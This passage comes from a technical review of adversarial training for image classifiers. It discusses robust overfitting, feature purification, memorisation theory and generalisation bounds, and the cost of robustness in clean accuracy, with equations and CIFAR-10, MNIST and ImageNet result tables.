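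Sabelli also shows that this kind of adversarial training behaves like clean training with a different learning rate and a penalty on large weights. With $q=\|\theta\|/r$, the multiplier on the learning rate and the strength of the penalty are

$$1+\epsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,q\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda=\frac{\epsilon^2+\epsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\,/q}{1+\epsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\,q}$$

Just after the switch in the example, $q$ is 5, so the effective learning rate is about five times the nominal one and the penalty is 0.23. A model starting from weights of length 0.1, with $r$ close to 1, would have a learning-rate multiplier of only 1.08 but a penalty of 8.3. A late start can therefore increase the effective step size sharply. Something similar may contribute to the collapse of fine-tuned networks after an abrupt switch, though a linear model can't establish this.

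If $q$ settles at a fixed value, so does the penalty. The final model then keeps a share $v/(v+\lambda)$ of the true weight in a direction where the inputs have variance $v$. For $\lambda=0.1$, this share is 91% at a variance of 1 and 9% at a variance of 0.01. Adversarial training therefore removes most of the weight in directions where the inputs vary little, much as it drops the weak features in the margin example.

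In clean least squares without label noise, a suitable constant learning rate guarantees that each step brings the weights closer to the best ones. No constant rate guarantees this in adversarial training, because the attacked loss stays above zero even at the best weights, so new examples keep moving the weights. This is a reason to lower the learning rate late in adversarial training.

The equations don't model the generalisation gap because they assume each training step uses a new example. The model therefore can't memorise examples, and training and test loss are equal on average. Real training goes through the same images many times.

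### Feature purification

A linear classifier can resist an attack on its weak features only by reducing their weights. A network with ReLU units can instead ignore inputs below a threshold. This difference is central to the theory of Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, whose proof starts adversarial training from a clean-trained network. In their data model, each input combines a few patterns with noise:

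$$x=Mz+\xi$$

The columns of $M$ are $d$ orthogonal patterns, $z$ gives the strength of each pattern in the input, and $\xi$ is noise. Each input contains only about $k$ patterns, where $k$ is smaller than $\sqrt d$, and each of these has a strength between $1/\sqrt k$ and 1. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the strengths, with similar weights for all patterns.

A perturbation of length around $1/\sqrt d$ is enough to fool a linear classifier, because tiny changes to all $d$ patterns add up. A classifier that ignores very weak patterns can resist perturbations of length up to nearly $1/\sqrt k$. With $d=10{,}000$ and $k=25$, these lengths are about 0.01 and 0.2.

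Clean training of a two-layer ReLU network doesn't find the robust solution. Many of its neurons end up with weights of the form

$$w_i\approx \Theta(1)\,M_j+\sum_{j'\ne j}\Theta\!\Big(\frac kd\Big)\,w^*_{j'}M_{j'}$$

where $\Theta$ means "of the order of" and $w^*_{j'}$ is the weight of pattern $j'$ in the rule for the label. The first term is the pattern in which the neuron specialises, which depends on its random starting weights. The second term, the dense mixture, contains a little of every other pattern.

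Dense mixtures form because each gradient step moves the weights in directions that correlate with the label on average, and the weighted sum of all patterns is one such direction. Training on clean data does not push the weights to remove the mixture. A typical input of length 1 contains few patterns, so the mixture's response to it is about $k/d$. A perturbation of the same length that points along the mixture produces a response of about $k/\sqrt d$, which is 100 times larger when $d=10{,}000$.

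Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, as $d$ grows, clean training brings clean test error close to zero and robust error close to 100%, even with unlimited training data. The same perturbation direction fools independently trained networks. Adversarial training then brings robust error close to zero for every perturbation within the budget, while changing the weights by a vanishing fraction of their size. Allen-Zhu and Li call this purification because it mostly removes the dense mixtures and keeps the patterns that clean training found.

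In the proof, when $k=d^{0.36}$, the clean phase takes on the order of $d^{1.01}/\eta$ steps and the adversarial phase about $d^{0.72}/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For $d=10{,}000$, the adversarial phase is about 14 times shorter, ignoring constants. This agrees with the rapid rise in robust accuracy seen in experiments after the switch to adversarial training.

The clean phase can also last far longer than necessary without preventing purification, because the learning rate never falls. The adversarial phase takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, so cutting the learning rate tenfold would make it ten times as long. This supports the view that Gupta and colleagues' late switches to adversarial training failed because the learning rate had dropped, not because clean training had lasted too long.

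Other predictions of the theory don't match real networks. It predicts that adversarial training leaves clean error close to zero and almost no robust generalisation gap, because it assumes a training set large enough to represent the whole distribution. It also predicts that training on one-step attacks makes the network robust to every attack, whereas real networks trained this way can suffer catastrophic overfitting. The theory treats data as combinations of a few independent patterns, which photographs are not, and practical networks have many layers and take much larger training steps than the networks it describes.

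### Clean-trained and random starts in the purification experiments

Allen-Zhu and Li compared the two starting points with a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. The last two attacks limit the overall length of the change and come from a method that also adds random noise to the images.

| Attack | Robust accuracy, random start | Robust accuracy, clean-trained start | Clean accuracy, random start | Clean accuracy, clean-trained start |
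|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 per pixel | 61.4% | 61.9% | 82.3% | 83.9% |
| 8/255 per pixel | 45.7% | 46.0% | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Length 0.5 | 59.8% | 60.0% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| Length 1 | 42.3% | 42.2% | 64.3% | 65.5% |

Starting adversarial training from a clean-trained model raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 2.1 points and changed robust accuracy by at most half a point. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with 20 epochs of clean training. The gain in clean accuracy may just come from the extra training. Adversarial training still reduced clean accuracy by 10 to 28 points from the 93.9% reached with clean training alone. The theory doesn't predict this drop.

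Another experiment tested whether adversarial training makes only small changes to the learned features. The researchers trained a ResNet-34 on adversarial examples for 50 epochs. They then froze its early layers, reset the later ones to random weights and trained those on clean data for 50 epochs. The resulting network had zero robust accuracy despite its robust early layers. Finally, they trained the later layers on adversarial examples again. In the layers they examined, most neurons' trained weights had little similarity to their random starting values, but the weights after clean training and after adversarial training were very similar.

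The design favours this result somewhat, because the last stage ended as soon as the network regained its original accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that longer training could have changed the neurons more. The learning rate returned to 0.1 at the start of each stage, so the network could still make large updates after the switch.

### Features that adversarial training may fail to learn

Zhou and Pei argue that adversarial training can miss useful features, and they use the predictions of a clean-trained network to guide it. Clean training may therefore be useful even if adversarial training from random weights can avoid dense mixtures, as Allen-Zhu and Li expect. Zhou and Pei combine dense mixtures with the idea that many pictures show their class in more than one way. For example, a car may be recognisable by its wheels, its windows or both.

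In one example, 60% of the pictures in a class contain two useful features, 20% contain only the first and 20% only the second. The network has already learned the first feature. Learning the second always lowers clean training error, because the network can then classify the pictures that contain only that feature. However, it can also raise error under attack, because the new feature is learned along with a dense mixture that adversarial training hasn't yet purified.

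Zhou and Pei give each feature a score of 1 for the correct class. The attack adds 0.9 to a wrong class through the first feature and 2.4 through the second. For pictures with both features, the probability of the correct class is

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{0.9}}\approx 52\%\ \text{ before,}\qquad \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{3.3}}\approx 21\%\ \text{ after}$$

the network learns the second feature. For pictures with only the second feature, they count the probability as zero before and get about 20% after. Averaged over all pictures in the class, the probability falls by about 15 percentage points, so adversarial training has no incentive to learn the second feature.

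A purified second feature, by contrast, would be worth learning. If the attack through it added only 0.9, learning it would raise the average probability by about 12 points, and it would help as long as the attack added less than about 1.5. But adversarial training may never get far enough to purify the feature. A clean first phase might also solve this problem, by teaching the network both features before the attacks begin. After the switch, such a network should be more accurate than one trained only on adversarial examples, mainly on pictures that lack one of the features.

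The same numbers also suggest a problem with this solution. Right after a clean phase, both features would be unpurified. If the attack adds 2.4 through each feature, the average probability of the correct class is 11% with both features and 16% with only the first. Adversarial training could therefore lower the loss by discarding the second feature, although purifying both would raise this probability to 54%. The calculation doesn't show which would happen. The purification theorem suggests that the network would keep both features, but it applies to a different data model.

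The result also depends on the chosen numbers and on an attack that can act through both features at full strength. Zhou and Pei assume that the network can't fit a picture by memorising its noise. Real networks can, so they could reach low robust training error on pictures with only the second feature without having learned that feature.

### How a network can generalise on clean data and overfit under attack

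Li and Li (2025) focus on memorisation in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They ask how a network can combine low clean test error and low robust training error with high robust test error. They first describe a classifier built to have all three properties. It returns a training picture's label for any input within the attack budget of that picture, and otherwise uses an ordinary clean-trained classifier. It therefore resists every attack on the training pictures but is as vulnerable as the ordinary classifier on new ones.

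A ReLU network needs roughly $N\times D$ extra weights to imitate this classifier, where $N$ is the number of training images and $D$ the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, this is about 154 million weights, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Li and Li also prove that, for some data distributions, a network that is robust on new inputs needs a number of weights that grows exponentially with $D$. This is a worst-case result, so a network that classifies photographs may need far fewer.

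They then prove that gradient descent can lead to such memorisation. Each input in their data model consists of several patches. One patch contains a signal of strength $\alpha$ that identifies the class, and the others contain random noise. The attack changes only the signal, but its budget is almost as large as $\alpha$, so it can remove nearly all of it. A two-layer convolutional network starts from random weights and trains on both clean and attacked inputs throughout. Learning has three phases:

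1. The network's response to the signal grows quickly until it can classify clean inputs.
2. The response then almost stops growing. Clean inputs already have a low loss, and attacked inputs contain too little signal to teach the network much more.
3. The network memorises the noise in each training input until it classifies the attacked versions correctly.

The second phase depends on the network's nonlinear units, which raise their input to a power. In an example with invented numbers, the power is 3, the signal strength is 10, the attack budget is 9.9 and the weight on the signal is 0.1. The response to a clean input is $(10\times0.1)^3=1$. An attack can cut the signal from 10 to 0.1, which reduces the response to $(0.1\times0.1)^3=0.000001$. At the end of training, clean test error and robust training error are close to zero, but robust test error is at least about 50%, because the network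 has memorised noise in the training inputs that doesn't appear in new ones.

A small simulation with 20 training inputs gave 100% robust training accuracy, 98.5% clean test accuracy and 17.5% robust test accuracy. However, the attack budget equalled the signal strength, so an attacker could erase the signal and no classifier could exceed 50% robust test accuracy. The simulation therefore illustrates memorisation but doesn't show that the network missed a robust solution.

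In experiments on real images, memorisation depended heavily on network capacity. When Li and Li made a WideResNet ten times as wide, robust training accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 64.2% to 99.6%. On MNIST, small networks were accurate when trained on clean images but predicted the same class for every digit when trained on adversarial examples.

The proof doesn't cover a late start, but its reasoning can be extended to one. The network would complete the first phase of learning during clean training. At the switch, the attack would remove nearly all the signal from the inputs, the loss on them would jump to about 0.69 (the logistic loss from assigning each class a probability of 50%), and the network would start to memorise noise. Robust training error would then fall while robust test error stayed near 50%, so the late start would delay memorisation but not prevent it.

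In real networks, unlike in the three-phase model, robust accuracy on test pictures also rises just after a switch. The usual perturbation budgets leave plenty of useful signal in most pictures. The model may better describe the late part of a run, when the network has learned most pictures and the remaining ones have few robust features. Lee and Chung's experiments with unlearnable pictures also suggest this.

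### Attacked data that become harder to learn

In adversarial training, the images change as the network changes. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Tian, 2025) studies these changing images separately from the network that produces them. The weights at a given epoch define a rule for attacking any image, and applying this rule to the whole dataset produces what Tian calls an induced distribution. Tian then uses ordinary training on the altered images to measure how well a network can learn from them.

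Networks generalised less well when trained on pictures attacked with weights from later in an adversarial training run. The trend closely followed that run's robust gap. Tian explains it by "local dispersion", roughly the extent to which an attack moves similar pictures apart, and derives an upper bound on the generalisation gap that rises with local dispersion. If the attack changes two nearly identical pictures in very different ways, learning one helps less with the other.

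Tian traces part of the problem to the sign function in PGD. If the gradient for one pixel is 0.001 in one picture and −0.001 in a very similar one, the attack moves the two pixels in opposite directions, although the gradients hardly differ. With a step size of 2/255, this increases the distance between them by up to 4/255. Other attacks that work in similar steps have related problems, so replacing the sign function wouldn't necessarily prevent robust overfitting.

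This account implies that the training pictures change suddenly at the switch, from fixed to attacked, and then become harder to learn as adversarial training continues. A run that switches later would have less time to reach the hardest pictures, so it could finish with a smaller robust generalisation gap, but having less time to memorise would have the same effect.

The correlation doesn't establish a cause either, because a network that has memorised its training pictures might produce attacks that are harder to learn from. Training on a fixed set of attacked pictures also differs from adversarial training, where the attacks change as the weights change.

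### A bound that averages over training rounds

Wang and colleagues argue directly for a clean first phase, using an upper bound on the final network's loss under attack. They divide training into $T$ rounds. The network after round $t$ is $h_t$, and $R_t(h_t)$ is its expected loss, or risk, on the data distribution of that round. The main step replaces the risk in the final round with an average:

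$$R_T(h_T)\le\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t(h_t)$$

This inequality holds if the risk never rises from one round to the next, because the final value is then no higher than the average. Wang and colleagues don't state any such condition, and a clean first phase tends to violate it because risk is low on clean data and jumps when adversarial examples are introduced.

Suppose that a share $c$ of the rounds is clean, with average risk $\bar R_{\text{clean}}$, and that the adversarial rounds have average risk $\bar R_{\text{adv}}$. The inequality holds only if

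$$\bar R_{\text{adv}}-R_T(h_T)\ \ge\ c\,\big(\bar R_{\text{adv}}-\bar R_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

In an invented example with 20% clean rounds, an average clean error of 20% and an average robust error of 55%, the inequality would require a final robust error of 48% or lower. A run that ended at 52% would violate it even though the run had improved during the adversarial phase. Robust overfitting makes this more likely because it raises the error in the last rounds.

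In an extreme case, a network trains for 99 clean rounds with an error of 10%, then for one adversarial round with an error of 95%. The average error over all 100 rounds is about 11%, which is almost useless for judging the final network.

The full bound adds a term for the changes in the data:

$$\frac LT\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}W_1(D_t,D_{t+1})$$

Here $D_t$ is the data distribution of round $t$, $W_1$ is the average distance the examples must move to turn one distribution into the next, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the input. The data don't change during the clean phase, so the switch contributes one large jump, which the formula divides by $T$. In the extreme case, the term could offset the missing risk only if $L\,W_1$ were about 100 times as large as the actual rise in error. Estimates of $L$ for real networks may well be that loose, but then the bound would be too high to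 be useful.

A sound version needs a different assumption, namely that training in each round doesn't raise the risk on that round's data. The risk can then increase between rounds only because the data change, which gives

$$R_T(h_T)\le R_1(h_1)+L\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}W_1(D_t,D_{t+1})$$

Extra clean rounds no longer weaken the effect of the switch to adversarial training. The averaged bound, by contrast, tends to fall as the clean phase gets longer, although robust accuracy in Wang and colleagues' experiments declined once that phase lasted 40 epochs or more.

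The bound also underestimates the generalisation gap. Its term for the limited size of the training set is of the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/p)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $p$ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. For 50,000 images and a 5% probability, this is about 0.8 percentage points before multiplying by any constant, whereas real robust generalisation gaps can reach tens of points. A term this small is valid for a network chosen independently of the training data, but the bound for a trained network needs another term to account for how flexibly the network can fit that data.

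Wang and colleagues suggest that the clean phase may make the network's features less sensitive to changes in the input, which would reduce the effect of the switch. Khromov and Singh's measurements give little support for this, because their estimates of overall sensitivity rose throughout clean training. Clean training may still separate the classes in a way that makes later adversarial training easier, but the bound contains no measure of that separation.

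## Whether robust training costs clean accuracy

In the first experiments, adversarial training lowered test error on unaltered images for MNIST but raised it slightly for ImageNet. Later work on colour photographs mostly found a loss of clean accuracy, often a large one. Researchers have since argued about whether any classifier could avoid this loss. Even if one could, current training methods might not find it, and changing when adversarial examples are introduced might not help.

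### A gain on MNIST and a loss on ImageNet

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network with dropout on a mix of clean and adversarial MNIST digits. Its test error was 0.84%, compared with 0.94% without adversarial examples, a difference of ten digits out of 10,000 that could be chance. The result was clearer for a larger network with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240. When trained only on clean digits, this network overfitted slightly and had a test error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error averaged 0.782% over five runs and never exceeded 0.83%.

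The improvement may not depend on adversarial examples as such. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) reports that a penalty on the loss gradient lowered the error of a similar network from 0.94% to 0.78%.

On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 78.4% to 77.6%. A deeper network's accuracy fell slightly less, from 78.7% to 78.1%. With 50,000 validation images, the 0.8-point drop is probably real, but the difference between the two networks' drops is too small to interpret.

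Both results fit Kurakin and colleagues' account of adversarial training as a regulariser, which raises training error but narrows the generalisation gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network fits a small dataset perfectly and has a test error of 1.1%. If regularisation raises training error to 0.1% and cuts the gap to 0.7 points, test error falls to 0.8%. On a large dataset, training error might rise from 15% to 17% while the gap shrinks from 7 points to 6, so test error rises from 22% to 23%.

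Another result from the same paper doesn't fit this explanation well. The ImageNet networks already used dropout, weight decay and label smoothing (training towards slightly less than full certainty). If adversarial training had regularised them too strongly, removing some of the other regularisers should have raised clean accuracy. Instead, turning off dropout, label smoothing or both lowered it by 0.1 to 0.5 points, and reducing weight decay lowered it too. These regularisers may work in different ways, so the test isn't decisive.

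Experiments that vary the amount of training data give the regulariser account more support. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks on subsets of several datasets. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST. The benefit shrank as the number of examples grew, and eventually the adversarially trained networks had lower clean accuracy than those trained only on clean data.

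The ImageNet networks that lost little clean accuracy also gained little robustness, because they resisted only one-step attacks. When Kurakin and colleagues trained on multi-step attacks, they gained no robustness and couldn't prevent clean accuracy from falling significantly.

### A problem with an unavoidable cost

Tsipras and colleagues argued that more data and better training can't always prevent robust training from reducing clean accuracy. They constructed a problem with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. One strong feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

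The average of all the weak features predicts the class well, even though each one alone is almost uninformative. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the average has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct class and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct more than 99.8% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06, or $2\eta$, can shift that mean to −0.03. A classifier that relies on the average is then almost always wrong, although 0.06 is tiny compared with the strong feature's value of 1 or −1.

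The theorem covers every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then against an attacker with a budget of at least $2\eta$,

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p=0.95$, the factor is $0.95/0.05=19$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has $\delta=0.01$, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. The limit is 76% at 96% clean accuracy. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

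The figure of 19% comes from inputs on which the strong and weak features disagree. In clean data, this happens when the strong feature is wrong, which is 5% of the time. A classifier with a total error of 1% can get at most a fifth of these inputs wrong, so it must follow the weak features on at least 80% of them. The attack reverses the weak features, so they now disagree with the strong feature in the 95% of cases where it is right. The classifier can't distinguish these inputs from the clean disagreements, so it still follows the weak features at least 80% of the time. It is therefore correct on at most 20% of the 95%, or 19% of all inputs. It can't make up the loss on the other 5%, because all the features there now point to the wrong class, and a classifier that went against all of them would fail on most clean inputs.

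Tsipras and colleagues also proved that a support vector machine, a standard linear method, has more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy on this problem when trained on clean data. When trained against the attack, it drops all the weak features and has an accuracy of $p$ on both clean and attacked inputs. The mechanism is the same as in the linear margin example with 100 weak features, but here no amount of data or training can recover the lost accuracy.

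### Clean error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, described the conflict by splitting robust error into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}}$$

Here $R_{\text{nat}}$ is clean error. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an allowed change to push them across. An attack succeeds only on inputs that are already misclassified or this close to the boundary, so the two errors always add up to robust error.

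This equation doesn't prove that a trade-off exists, since both parts could be zero. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated one with an example in which inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1 and the correct class alternates between strips of width $\epsilon$. The perfect classifier has a clean error of zero, but every input is within $\epsilon$ of the next strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half of the inputs, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%, which is the best possible.

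Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part of the error:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\frac1\lambda\max_{x'}L(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalises any difference between the outputs on a clean input $x$ and its attacked version $x'$, whether or not the answer is correct. Raising $1/\lambda$ gives more weight to robustness. The table shows error rates for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, with the boundary error calculated by subtraction.

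| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.4 | 12.1% | 46.4% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 37.0% | 51.8% |
| 3 | 16.2% | 34.2% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

As the weight rises, each one-point reduction in robust error comes with a larger increase in clean error. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers robust error by 15 points and raises clean error by 3.4, whereas raising it from 3 to 5 lowers robust error by one point and raises clean error by two. On MNIST, the same method raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% at a perturbation budget of 0.1, while clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point.

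The sweep covers only one training method, one network and 50,000 images. Its results would look much the same whether the trade-off came from the images or from the training method.

### Attacks that change the right answer

Both theoretical examples assume that an attack can make an input match one from another class, which may not be true for photographs. In the striped example, the attack can move an input to a place where the correct label is different. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacked input with conflicting features looks exactly like a clean input from the other class, so even someone who knew the true probabilities would get it wrong.

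Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) objected in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that small changes to a photograph don't change what it shows. They call a perturbation consistent if it leaves the probabilities of the labels unchanged. People can classify both the original and the altered picture, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist, and the trade-off should disappear with unlimited data.

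Tsipras and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. On some benchmarks, people are less accurate than neural networks, possibly because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. Human robustness therefore doesn't show that a classifier can be robust and also match the best network's clean accuracy. They added that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks get some of their accuracy from fragile patterns and will lose it when training stops them from relying on those patterns.

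### How correct extra data can raise clean error

Raghunathan and colleagues proposed instead that the loss occurs because training on too little data leads to the wrong solution. They studied linear regression without noise, where one set of true weights $\theta^*$ predicts the output perfectly for every input, attacked or not. The model has more weights than training examples, so many solutions fit the data, and training finds the one with the smallest weights.

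Suppose a model has three inputs and the true weights are (1, 0, 1). If the only training example is (0, 0, 1), the learned weights are (0, 0, 1). Adding the example (1, 1, 0), with its correct value of 1, requires the first two weights to add up to 1, and the smallest weights that do so are 0.5 and 0.5. This moves the first weight closer to its true value of 1 but moves the second away from its true value of 0.

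The effect on clean error depends on how much each input varies in new data. If the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the expected squared error was

$$1\times(0-1)^2+10\times(0-0)^2=1$$

with one example, and becomes

$$1\times(0.5-1)^2+10\times(0.5-0)^2=2.75$$

with two. Clean error has nearly tripled although the added example was correct. A further example that pinned down the first weight would bring the error to zero, so the cost comes entirely from missing data.

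On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the difference in clean error between adversarial and clean training shrank as the training set grew. This seems to contradict Tsipras and colleagues, whose adversarially trained networks fell behind as data increased. Both results can be right if the difference first grows and then shrinks as data increases. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, Min and colleagues proved that this happens in a simple model when perturbations are small, and that the difference vanishes with unlimited data. When perturbations are large enough to change the correct answer, the difference remains however much data there is. Neither experiment alone therefore shows what would happen with unlimited data.

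### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how many examples robust learning needs in a problem where a good robust classifier certainly exists. Each class is a cloud of points around its own mean, and the two means are $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. With $d$ inputs and a suitable amount of noise, a single example is enough to learn a classifier with a clean error of 1% or less. For a robust error that low, the number of examples must grow roughly as

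$$n\propto\epsilon^2\sqrt d$$

The number of training examples that suffices is only about a factor of $\log d$ larger than the number any learning algorithm needs, so a better training method can't avoid the requirement.

In an invented case, extra training examples make a classifier more robust by reducing the noise in its weights. Each example has 10,000 features. The class means are 1 or −1 in each feature, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and an attack can change each feature by up to 0.25. A classifier trained on one example can use that example as its weights. On new examples, its margin averages 10,000 and typically varies by about 2,500, so it is almost never wrong. But each weight is mostly noise, and the attack exploits every weight, lowering the margin by about 10,200. The classifier is then wrong on roughly half of the attacked examples. Averaging ten training examples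 removes much of the noise, so the attack lowers the margin by only about 3,800 and the classifier resists nearly every attack.

In this model, the extra examples make the classifier robust without reducing clean accuracy. The model explains high robust test error better than it explains lower clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues were motivated by the gap between robust training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their network correctly classified nearly all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images, while its clean test accuracy was about 87%.

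They also found that the type of classifier can matter as much as the amount of data. In their second model, every input is either +1 or −1 before the attack. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to become robust. A classifier that first rounds each input back to +1 or −1 removes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example. MNIST digits are mostly black and white, and networks with a rounding layer needed far fewer of them to become robust. Photographs lack this simple structure, which may be one reason robust training reduces clean accuracy much less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

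### Whether separated classes are enough

No classifier can protect two pictures of different classes if an attacker can change both into the same picture. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to $\epsilon$ can do this when the pictures are less than $2\epsilon$ apart, where distance is the largest difference in any single pixel value. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance from every picture to the nearest training picture with a different label.

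| Dataset | Budget $\epsilon$ | Required distance $2\epsilon$ | Smallest distance within training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones. Yang and colleagues left out a few duplicate pictures with conflicting labels and some very noisy ones. The MNIST budget in the table is also small. At the more common budget of 0.3, the required distance is 0.6, which is much closer to the smallest distance. At 0.4, the required distance exceeds the smallest distance.

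They then proved that a perfect classifier exists whenever the classes are at least $2r$ apart. It measures the distance from the input to every class and picks the nearest:

$$f_i(x)=\frac{\text{dist}(x,\text{class }i)}{r}$$

A clean input has a distance of zero to its own class and at least $2r$ to any other. A change smaller than $r$ leaves the input within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from any other, so the answer stays the same. The function also changes slowly around the data, with a local Lipschitz constant of $1/r$. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off isn't inherent in these datasets and comes from current training methods.

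The classifier in the proof relies on the distance from an input to every picture that could belong to each class. With only a training set, it can use only the distances to the training pictures, which makes it a nearest-neighbour classifier. On photographs, nearest neighbours in pixel values are a poor guide to the class. The theorem therefore proves that a good classifier exists without giving a way to learn it, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to train such a network.

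In the example with 10,000 inputs, a nearly perfect robust classifier exists, but no method could learn to be robust from too few examples. Two points from different classes typically differ by more than 25 in at least one feature, and a distance of only 0.5 is required, so the classes are extremely well separated by the measure of Yang and colleagues. These large distances are not very informative, however, because two points from the same class are almost as far apart. When there are thousands of features, at least one of them nearly always differs a lot.

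The measurements are still evidence against the strongest form of the pessimistic view. Classes touch in the striped example and overlap in Tsipras and colleagues' example, but they do neither in these datasets at the usual budgets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some possible pictures from different classes may be closer together, but such pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem may describe how networks use fragile features without describing a limit for these datasets.

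However, people's judgements of attacked pictures suggest that some limit may exist for CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested people on attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy under such attacks would level off near 90%, because some attacked pictures no longer clearly show their original class. An attack within 8/255 can therefore sometimes change the right answer, even if no other picture in the dataset is that close. Their evaluation was small, and it concerns the highest possible robust accuracy, not how much clean accuracy a network would have to give up to reach it.

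### How the cost depends on the budget

Robust training may reduce clean accuracy only when attacks are strong. In the linear least-squares model that Sabelli analysed, the true weights remain optimal until the attack budget passes a threshold, and below it adversarial training causes no lasting increase in clean error. Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, argued for a similar sharp change, with adversarial training performing about as well as clean training when attacks are weak and much worse when they are strong. They proved this for linear regression and supported it with experiments on neural networks.

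Tsipras and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at several budgets, either on adversarial examples alone or on equal numbers of clean and adversarial examples. The network trained on clean examples was 92.2% accurate.

| Budget | Clean accuracy, adversarial only | Clean accuracy, half clean | Robust accuracy, adversarial only | Robust accuracy, half clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 90.1% | 69.9% | 69.1% |
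| 4/255 | 86.5% | 88.3% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 84.7% | 41.9% | 37.6% |

Training only on adversarial examples lowers clean accuracy by 2.6, 5.7 and 12.6 points, so the drop roughly doubles each time the budget doubles. These figures show no threshold below which clean accuracy is unaffected, though one could lie below 2/255. A threshold is easier to see on MNIST, where clean accuracy didn't change at a budget of 0.1 but fell by 0.3 points at 0.2 and by 1.9 points at 0.3. On CIFAR-10 with a limit on the overall length of the change, the smallest budget lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, which could be chance, and the largest lowered it by 16.5.

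Mixing in clean images moves networks along the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy but doesn't remove it. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by 5.1 points and lowered robust accuracy by 4.4. MNIST at 0.3 was an exception, with clean accuracy rising 1.8 points and robust accuracy falling only 0.4.

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, proved for a linear problem that adversarial training with very few examples can produce higher robust error than clean training. They found the same on image datasets, but with visible changes that remove information about the class, such as covering part of the object. The result doesn't carry over directly to small changes in every pixel, but it does show that adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy without improving robustness.

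### What current methods pay

Raghunathan and colleagues used robust self-training to test whether more data would reduce the loss of clean accuracy in practice. An ordinary classifier labels 500,000 extra images for adversarial training, as in the semi-supervised runs of Rice and colleagues. All the networks in the table are WideResNets on CIFAR-10, and the attack is PGD-20 at 8/255.

| Training method | Extra pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
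|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Clean | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

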